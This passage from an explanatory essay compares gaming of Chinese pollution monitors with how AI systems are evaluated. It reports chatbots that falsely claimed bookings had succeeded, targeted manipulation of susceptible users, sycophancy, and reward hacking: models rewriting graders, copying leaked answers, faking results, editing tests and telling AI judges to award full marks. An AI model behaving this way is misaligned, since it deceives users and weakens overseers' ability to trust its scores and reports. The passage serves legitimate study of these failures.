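Officials can also neglect pollution that stations record if nobody rewards them for reducing it. The national plan for 2006 to 2010 set targets for only one water pollutant, COD. All eleven provinces along the Yangtze met them, and Shanghai cut its emissions by 28% against a target of 15%. But the share of the river's water that failed the drinking standard rose from 20% in the early 2000s to over 30% in 2010.

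*The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues, 2016) offers two explanations. Regulation tightened most in the cities near the mouth of the river, so the paper and chemical industries shifted upstream, where their waste flows past more cities on its way to the sea. Officials also made little effort to reduce petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol, which are more harmful than COD but did not count towards promotion.

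When the factories moved, the problem was the same as when a teacher drills what the test covers. It was not displacement in the relevant sense, because nobody had just closed off a way of falsifying the data. The evidence on regulation is also indirect, since Chen and colleagues measure a city's strictness by the share of its annual work report devoted to the environment. They find, however, that this share rises and falls with more conventional measures, such as pollution fees and abatement spending.

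The Yangtze case shows that a proxy can be invalid even when the measuring channel carries the right information. The stations had measured mercury and lead, and the figures were in the national yearbooks. Authenticating those figures would have made no difference, because the central government had left both metals out of the targets.

### Whether whole cities got cleaner

Yang and colleagues could not detect an improvement across whole cities, but Axbard and Deng (2024) did in *Informed Enforcement*. They studied the last wave of the rollout, in which 177 mostly smaller cities received their first automated monitors in 2015. They conclude that monitoring led local governments to punish more polluters, target them better, and reduce pollution overall.

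The working-paper version, Axbard and Deng (2020), used 55,000 penalty records to identify which factories each city had punished and how far each was from a monitor. After the monitors arrived, factories within 10 km of one became 60% more likely to be penalized for air pollution, compared with factories farther away in the same city. Penalties for water pollution and solid waste did not change. Cities also stepped up enforcement in dry periods, when pollution is high because less rain washes dust out of the air, which they had not done before they had monitors.

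Axbard and Deng measured the effect on whole cities by using the central government's rules for allocating monitors, which are based on a city's population and the size of its built-up area. Cities of almost the same size can receive different numbers of monitors if they fall on either side of a threshold. This comparison and two other methods gave consistent results: each additional monitor led to about 20% more enforcement and about 3% less haze over the entire city, as measured by satellite. The median city had three monitors. The effects seem to have depended on whether the mayor could still expect promotion.

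La Nauze and Tan (2024), in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, reran the analysis and reproduced the main claims, finding only minor anomalies in the code that made no material difference. In the published estimates, being within 10 km of a monitor raises the probability of a penalty by 0.33 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.46%. That result held when they changed the control variables, corrected for testing several hypotheses at once, and compared it with the results of randomly reassigned treatments. These checks support the finding on enforcement but provide less evidence about the fall in pollution across whole cities.

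The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that cities concentrated on the area around their monitors. Their findings on the total differ, but they made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues estimated what happened when monitors became automated, across all three waves. Axbard and Deng compared cities with more monitors to cities with fewer, in places that previously had no systematic monitoring. A city's second or third monitor does more than secure an existing reading, because it brings more factories within range and so makes M a better guide to G.

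Local cleaning can also improve a city's average. In Axbard and Deng's sample, 40% of the factories stood within 10 km of a monitor, so a city that punished only those factories would still cover a large part of its industry. The effect that Yang and colleagues could not distinguish from zero may also have been a modest improvement. Both findings fit the earlier case of a city with a quota, where making the monitor tamper-proof leads to more cleaning both beside it and across the city.

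Axbard and Deng also found evidence in favour of securing the monitors. After outside firms took over the stations in 2016, ground readings followed the satellite data more closely, which suggests less manipulation. An additional monitor also had a substantially larger effect on enforcement and pollution than before. Axbard and Deng treat this comparison cautiously because it requires strong assumptions. If the comparison is right, displacement did some good, because preventing forgery pushed cities towards real enforcement.

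### Cities and their new station operators

The central government planned the change of operators carefully. It divided the country into twelve lots, each with cities from several provinces, and gave two lots to each of six firms. It usually split a province between two operators, and the firms did not run stations in their home cities. It also paid all the operating costs, so that no city paid the firm that measured its air.

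But cities also buy their own monitoring services, for industrial zones and outlying areas, and the same six firms sell them. Fisman and colleagues collected 431 such contracts from 2015 to 2018. They compared each city's dealings with its assigned operator to its dealings with the other five firms, which had no control over its readings. Before the reform, the average probability of a contract in any quarter was 12.5% among pairs of city and firm that did business at some point. After the reform, it rose by 16.6 percentage points for assigned operators relative to the other firms. When pairs that never did business are included, the increase is 1.2 points on a base of 0.9%.

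The increase began as soon as the reform did. It came from cities whose Communist Party secretary would be 57 or younger at the National People's Congress of 2018, and therefore still eligible for promotion. Fisman and colleagues found no effect in cities whose secretary would be 58 or older.

After a city signed its first contract with its own operator, reported PM2.5 fell by about 5.5%, while the satellite estimate for the surrounding area did not change. Before the contract, a factory had about a 3% chance of an air-pollution penalty in a given quarter. Afterwards, that chance fell by roughly one percentage point for factories within 15 km of a station and rose by slightly more than one point for those 30 to 45 km away, which tend to be smaller and cleaner. The city apparently no longer needed to penalise its largest factories to get favourable readings.

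Fisman and colleagues interpret this as an unspoken exchange of contracts for better readings. Nobody has documented such a bargain, and the cities that signed contracts chose to do so. An operator might have produced low readings first and received the contract as a reward, but readings did not start falling before the contract. Most of the statistical methods that Fisman and colleagues tried gave similar results, although one produced a smaller and less precise estimate.

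A weakness of the satellite comparison that matters more for the argument about channels is that the main data come in cells about 55 km across. If a city washed the streets around its stations every morning, the ground readings would correctly fall, but the satellite reading for the whole cell would hardly change. Fisman and colleagues repeated the test with haze measurements at 1 km resolution, averaged within 5 km of each station, and again saw no change. That makes a broad local clean-up unlikely, but it can't rule out a mist cannon that affects only the nearest few hundred metres.

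They suspect that the drop in reported PM2.5 after a contract came from spraying water. The stations ran automatically, so they think it unlikely that anyone altered the data. They also found that the drop was smaller in wetter periods, at about 3.5% when rainfall was one standard deviation above normal. This is consistent with spraying, which achieves little when rain has already cleared the air. The operator would then have contributed mainly by failing to object. Shaoyang's water trucks were spraying a year after the outside firms had taken over.

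So it is unclear which part of the chain failed. The channel failed if an operator blocked an inlet, but it worked if the operator ignored a truck outside the fence.

When cities lost direct control of their stations, they began to favour the firm that had gained it. This is the best evidence of displacement among the Chinese studies. Axbard and Deng's finding that readings improved under the new operators can still be true on average. Of the cities that bought anything from the six firms, 39% bought from their own operator at least once, so most stations may have become more reliable while a minority did not.

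Fisman and colleagues also estimate how much the contracts harmed real air quality, but this estimate is less reliable. Among cities that were heavily polluted to begin with, satellite estimates of PM2.5 fell by 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre less in those that had signed a contract with their own operator. Axbard and Deng had put the benefit of real-time monitoring at 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, so Fisman and colleagues conclude that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement. But Axbard and Deng measured the effect of installing monitors in 2015, not the change of operators, and the cities that signed contracts were larger and dirtier than the rest.

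The central government could have barred the six firms from selling to the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues suggest such a rule but add that it might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations.

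## When the measurement is a person's report

Suppose the central government replaces its monitor with a panel of residents. Each month, every member uses a phone to rate the city's air from 0 to 100. The phone signs the rating, and the city's bonus depends on the average. The government can use the signatures to confirm that the ratings came from the panel. AI developers similarly ask people to rate a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to earn higher ratings.

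Some Chinese cities apparently got better air-quality readings from their station operators by buying services from them. A resident's report can be wrong without any such deal, because she can sincerely misjudge the air.

### Four ways to raise a sincere rating

There are now more steps between the air and the report:

G → O → B → M → R, and V → M

O is what the resident observes, B is what she believes about the air, V is what she wants from it, and M is the judgement she reaches. The signature protects only the last arrow, from M to R.

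The city can control what the resident sees, which changes O. If the factories run only at night, the sky is clear whenever she looks up. It can persuade her of something false, which changes B, for instance by announcing that the grey haze is sea mist. It can change what she wants, which changes V, perhaps with a campaign that makes residents proud of a smoky skyline because it means jobs. It can also target people who are easily influenced, for instance by sending the sea mist announcement only to residents who believe whatever the city tells them. Targeting adds an arrow from the resident's character to the city's choice of what to do to her. This makes the other methods easier but doesn't act on a new part of the chain.

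Bribery tampers with the channel, unlike the other methods, which all change M. If the city pays a resident to send in 90 when she thinks the air deserves 50, this is still tampering even though her signature is valid.

The campaign for smoky skylines may also affect the goal itself. If the government wants residents to have healthy lungs, the campaign only spoils the measurement. If it wants them to be content with their air, the campaign has achieved that goal, though probably not as the government intended.

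### An evaluator who sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an AI agent knows everything about its task but the human evaluator sees only part of it. The evaluator compares pairs of runs and tends to prefer the one she expects to be worth more, given what she saw. If the same events always look the same to her, training on her choices rewards the agent for how good its work looks to her.

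For any way of behaving, her errors fit into one equation:

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the behaviour that training favours is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not have the highest apparent value, then the favoured behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one. Her errors must account for the difference. She must overestimate the favoured behaviour more than the best one, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification, or both.

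Overjustification is harmful even though it leaves the evaluator better informed, because the agent gives up real value to inform her. Lang and colleagues compare the agent to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the drivers. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. A hidden failure loses 6 points, because the user also minds the concealment.

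A log that shows only the drivers is therefore ambiguous. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it may have failed and hidden the failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time) | Apparent value (evaluator 50% suspicious) | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time) | Apparent value (evaluator 90% suspicious) |
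|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA works half the time, the agent should try it openly, but training favours deceptive inflation, where the agent hides the errors and the evaluator overestimates the result by 1.5 on average. When CUDA rarely works, the agent should stop, but to a suspicious evaluator stopping looks like a cover-up. Training then favours overjustification, where the agent openly makes an attempt that will probably fail, since the error message at least proves that it hid nothing.

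Greater suspicion helps in the first situation, where hiding no longer benefits the agent once the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means a failure was hidden. In the second, no level of suspicion leads the agent to stop, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while a hidden attempt produces it only when CUDA fails.

Developers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view if they knew exactly what she believed on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four cases where ordinary training had gone wrong, including the two in the table. The corrected training found the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, where CUDA works half the time, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent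 suppressed error messages, so developers cannot infer from the evaluator's choices how she values each of these two outcomes.

Their model leaves out an agent that tells the evaluator how things went. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots that could do this. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs up or down. In one task the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it avoided the subject by questioning whether the user really wanted to travel. Every thumbs up did come from the simulated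 user it was attributed to.

### More convincing, but no more correct

A person can also see everything and still reach the wrong conclusion, especially in a hurry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method of training a language model on people's judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more likely.

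Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's outputs on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The outputs covered 250 questions per task and came from the model before and after training, and the judges didn't know which version had produced them.

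| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model built from general user preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

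The outputs were barely more correct than before. The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and wrong programs often passed every test a student thought to write. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model improved and misled people far less often.

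These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They fixed these problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

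So the table is weak evidence about what ordinary training does. It may still be evidence about evaluators, because the criticism concerns how Wen and colleagues trained their models, and the evaluators did approve those models' wrong answers more often. The size of the effect under sound training is still unknown.

Newer experiments give better evidence that AI systems can change people's minds when that is their task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human experts included world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the final experiment, AI was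 more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. If AI systems can persuade people this easily, the argument's premise about the effort required is more likely to hold. But the experiments do not show that a system trained on ratings for some other task would start persuading people unprompted.

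### Two users in a hundred

A chatbot that flatters everyone may annoy most of its users. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit gains one point of approval from each susceptible user and loses one from everybody else. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.02. Optimizing for approval therefore favors encouraging just those users, even for so small a gain, if the system can tell the two groups apart.

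Williams and colleagues tested this with a therapy chatbot. Simulated users described a temptation, such as drugs, violence or theft. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. Others came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

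This behaviour is hard to find by sampling. An auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and sometimes scored better. Two attempts to train the behaviour away had limited effect and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The main weakness of this work is that its users are simulated. Williams and colleagues accept that the feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting, and argue only that some minority of people plausibly rate chatbots this way. They also deliberately made one task unrealistic by letting users who followed harmful advice enjoy the result and reward the chatbot for it later in the same conversation.

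A real case of harmful user feedback came a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to company statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes weakened the influence of OpenAI's main reward signal.

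*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare how different groups react to different versions. Those tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they measured whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI had already used thumbs ratings to train the model to give answers that users liked.

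This did not require anyone to forge a thumbs up. Unlike the therapy experiment, the episode is evidence about flattery in general, not about targeting. Scale matters for both. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and 2% of that would be ten million.

### Ratings from someone the AI has changed

So far the user's wishes have stayed fixed while the AI changed what she saw or believed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant aims to maximize her future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. It therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating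 badly and feeling satisfied.

In their model, each action of the AI can change both the world and the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person's rating of an event can therefore depend on their state when they judge it. For example, Bob's AI can show him conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but it makes him a believer, and from then on he rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him the theories for two rounds gives the same total as doing nothing. Over three or more rounds it gives a higher total, so an AI that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will always convert him. Each of Bob's ratings is a sincere and correct report of what he wants at the time.

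Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. They consider a person who has two possible states of mind and can change permanently from one to the other. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause this change if it can earn a higher long-run average rating after the change than it ever could without it.

Making the AI short-sighted removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait gets a click but makes the reader trust the site less afterward. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may not.

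### What separates teaching from manipulation

Teachers also change what people believe and want. If a school teaches residents that fine particles can be dangerous even when the sky looks clear, their ratings of the city's air will probably fall and become more accurate. A ban on influencing the panel would forbid this lesson along with the story about sea mist. Without a ban, a city that earns a bonus for high ratings has no reason to offer the lesson.

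One proposal is to allow influence that uses only true statements, but a selection of true statements can still mislead. A resident might hear forty true facts in favour of the city's air policy and none against it, and have no time to look for what the city left out. If AI systems persuade mainly by supplying more information than people can, such cases will be common.

Another test is whether the person's judgement follows the goal more closely afterwards. If the air got worse, a resident who had taken the school's lesson would be more likely to notice, and one who believed in sea mist would be less likely. This test deals with the forty facts, at least in principle. But the city could also teach residents, truthfully, to check their windowsills for dust. Their ratings would then follow dust more closely, and they might give less attention to a toxic gas that leaves no dust.

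Tests like these need a goal that stays fixed while the person changes. When the goal is to give people what they want, someone has to decide which of their changing preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide and find a weakness in each. Two more of their characters help show why. Charlie talks to a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate living as one.

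| Which preferences count | A case that troubles the proposal |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because his later ratings outweigh his first objection |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one round, because only the believer's opinion counts |
| Those the person has at the start | The chatbot goes on encouraging Charlie's unhealthy thinking, even if he would have come to question it |
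| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI pushes Derek into a life he hates, because without it he would have kept his ambition |
| Those at each moment, but the AI may not alter them | A therapist or tutor could not do the job |
| Only those behind the immediate reaction | The AI serves clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and if they choose Derek's ambition, he ends up miserable |
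| All of them, so the AI may act only if no possible version of the person does worse than if it had done nothing | The AI may never show Bob a conspiracy theory, but a patient who resents treatment while ill could also block a cure |

Carroll and colleagues make the last proposal themselves. It would have protected Bob, and it allows influence that every version of a person would welcome. But it is too cautious, because doing nothing is often the only option that no version objects to.

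The numbers in such a model are not enough to determine whether the influence is desirable. Carroll and colleagues found that the same numbers with a different story can make it look desirable. For instance, a child who hates practising the violin and comes to love it could have the same ratings as Bob, −100 at first and +100 later. Most people would call the violin lessons education, and would probably cite how the teacher taught or what the child can now do, neither of which the ratings record.

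People's preferences could also cover the changes themselves. Alice could then object to being soothed, whatever she later came to think of the food. Her original instruction to refuse future requests was already a preference of this kind. But the later Alice, who wants fast food and tells the assistant to forget the rule, may also have a view on who should be allowed to influence her. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will settle which Alice's view should count. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

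## Which reward hacks in AI training a secured grader would stop

For some tasks, developers can replace human ratings with a grading program. If an AI agent writes software, the grader can run tests on the code and give a reward when every test passes. The goal G is software that does what the user asked for, the measured state M is the work the agent hands in, and the report R is the score. The grader is the channel, and it is secured if the agent can affect the score only through the work it hands in.

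The distinction between gaming and tampering, which Everitt and colleagues took over from earlier researchers, covers reward hacking in general. They also divide tampering by its target, which may be the reward function, the human feedback that trains it, or its input. On this division, a secured grader should stop tampering with the reward function and do nothing about gaming. Documented cases don't divide so neatly, and it helps to sort them into five kinds:

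- The agent alters the grader or its output.
- The agent finds the answers and copies them.
- The agent hands in work that passes the tests without solving the task.
- Correct work fails, or incomplete work passes, because the tests are wrong.
- The agent wins over an AI model that acts as judge.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data and searching logs, and recorded every command they ran. Altering evaluation code or settings made up 19% of the exploits, using leaked answers 24%, and skipping or faking required steps 31%. Making the grader tamper-proof would have stopped only the first kind, about one in five exploits in this sample. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the mix may have changed since.

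### Altering the grader

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found clear cases in which o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, altered its grader. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one task where o3 replaced an evaluation routine with one that always reported success, and another where it redefined equality so that any answer matched the right one. Both changes raised the score without improving the work. They are examples of channel tampering, which a secured grader would have stopped.

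METR counted reward hacks of every kind and found them in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of software tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on a collection of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. o3 could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks, which may have made the function easier to bypass and drawn the model's attention to the possibility of doing so. The research tasks may also have been harder, and they used different supporting software. When asked whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this.

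A software grader is harder to secure than a pollution monitor because it has to run the code it measures, and that code can sometimes reach the tests, the clock or the comparison routine running beside it. Developers therefore have to run the submission in one environment and judge its output in another.

Securing the grader may have a benefit beyond accurate scores. According to Thaman's summary of Anthropic's 2025 study of production training, a model that learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to show broader misalignment in some evaluations, including sabotage-like behaviour, and certain countermeasures reduced the effect. A secured grader would remove some opportunities to learn reward hacking, but models might still learn it from the hacks it doesn't stop.

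### Reading the answers

In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, o3 found the grader's precomputed list in a neighbouring folder and copied it in two steps. The identifiers were correct, so the grader marked the task as solved. That result would suit a user who needed only the list, but it was worthless to a developer training an agent to search logs.

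A tamper-proof grader would have given the same mark, because nobody tampered with the grader. Preventing this kind of hack requires secrecy, which is separate from integrity and which signatures do not provide. When Thaman removed the folder, the same agent solved the task honestly.

The answers may also have leaked long before the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected from real problems in open-source projects, and models do not see the tests that check their code. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company examined could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a specifically named parameter that the task description didn't clearly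 call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped a similar benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories during the test. According to a second-hand account in Hyrax (2026), the software company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the version history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% applies to the runs that scored 87.1%, the model had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points, so it still solved roughly three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved. Without the shortcut,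 the model seems to have mostly done the work, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training.

Leaked answers can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In one task the model used its interim submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it got hold of hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR treated these attempts:

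| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Authenticating the scores would not help METR choose between the three figures, because it would only confirm that the grader recorded a pass, and someone would still have to check whether the model copied the answer.

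### Passing the tests without solving the task

Thaman also had models prepare data, train a small predictor on it and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the grading program and saw that it only checked for a file and some numbers in the right format. The model submitted an empty file and invented the numbers. In its reasoning, it described this as producing a valid submission under time constraints.

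A secured grader would have passed this submission, as the original did. Thaman caught it with a separate check that recomputed the results on hidden data. Hiding the checker would have helped a little, since the model got the idea from reading it, but anyone can guess that a checker may be superficial.

Superficial checkers are common. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 tasks without showing them the graders' code. The models found at least one in 22% of the tasks. One script that was supposed to monitor disks reported each disk's health based on its name instead of the diagnostic data. In a task about setting up a virtual display, agents found three unrelated ways to fake the display, so fixing one could have left the other two open.

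A benchmark with unsolvable tasks makes this kind of cheating easier to count. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built one, *ImpossibleBench*, by changing the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass meant the model had cheated. When they changed a single expected value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of a set of self-contained puzzles.

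Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected output, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. In a borderline case of tampering, the submitted code returned an object defined to be equal to whatever the test compared it with. The test file stayed intact, so a seal on it would not have caught this, but the comparison no longer checked the answer. This counts as tampering if the grader's specification covers how it compares values.

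How often models cheat depends partly on how much effort honest work takes. Thaman made tasks harder while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged, which raised the typical number of steps in an honest solution from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, too small a change to mean much by itself, and o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%. This fits the premise that models favor the route that takes less effort. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they made tasks impossible, with more cheating on tasks that had originally been easy. But honest work could never pass those tests, so its difficulty no longer mattered, and cheating was probably easier where there was less code to understand.

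### When the tests are wrong

A model can also get the wrong score without hacking anything. OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the task did not specify. For example, one test file imported a function by a name that the task never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not request. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

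OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. The faults include tests that are too strict and tests that pass incomplete work.

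The best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so because a test was too lax, because it guessed an unstated requirement correctly, or because it had seen the answer, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Securing the grader would change none of this, because the tests ran as written and reported their results correctly. These are failures of validity, like a monitor that engineers happened to put in a park. In training, the agent would lose reward for some correct work and gain it for some incomplete work. An agent that learned to guess what the test's author had in mind would earn more reward than one that followed the instructions.

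### Winning over an AI judge

Where no program can check the work, developers can have another AI model judge it. This has the same problem as the persuaded resident. A signature can show which judge gave which verdict, but the verdict still depends on what the agent wrote.

Zhong and colleagues measured how well AI models detect cheating, using transcripts in which a model had passed an impossible task and so must have cheated. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on self-contained puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real software projects. In one of the software tasks, the instructions were to stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required the old setting to override the new one whenever both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and explained that this preserved backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.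 Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had meant to mislead or had misunderstood the task.

These judges only reviewed work after the fact, and the model wasn't being trained to get past them, so the figures may be too optimistic for a judge whose verdict determines the reward. METR expects training against a judge to favour answers that convince it over answers that do what the user wanted. It also warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating encourages cheating that the monitor misses. It considers repairing the exploited grader a sounder response, though a harder one.

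A submission can also win over a judge in a way that looks more like tampering, by including a sentence that tells the judge to award full marks. The judge reads both the submission and its own instructions as text, so it may follow that sentence. Developers can reduce this risk by clearly marking which text is the submission, but the judge still has to read it.

### Blocked exploits and their replacements

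The direct test of displacement is to secure a grader and count what agents do afterwards. Zhong and colleagues did a simple version by making the tests read-only. This worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Its cheating rate fell, so it did not switch completely to other methods. Read-only tests did not stop those other methods, which OpenAI's models used more. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero in every model, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

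Thaman combined four measures: removing unnecessary files, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and isolating the grader behind stricter format checks. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). If models had replaced every blocked exploit with another, the exploit rate would not have fallen. Applied one at a time, the measures cut exploits by 20% to 42%. If their effects were independent, all four together would have left a rate of 1.3%. The actual rate was lower, as one would expect if models that lose one shortcut sometimes take another that is still open, but the difference is within the margin of error. Thaman's detection rules may also miss new kinds of exploit, including any that replaced the old ones.

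These models were given tasks to do and cheated only occasionally. Zeng and colleagues told their models to cheat, which makes displacement most likely. They first isolated the grader so that it received only the agent's output files. Then, for up to 15 rounds, one AI model looked for exploits in the isolated grader and another repaired it. Finally, stronger models attacked the repaired grader. The table gives the success rates of Claude Opus 5 on 102 programming and system-administration tasks.

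| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks guided by published exploits | Attacks by a model that can read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Repaired only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Isolated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

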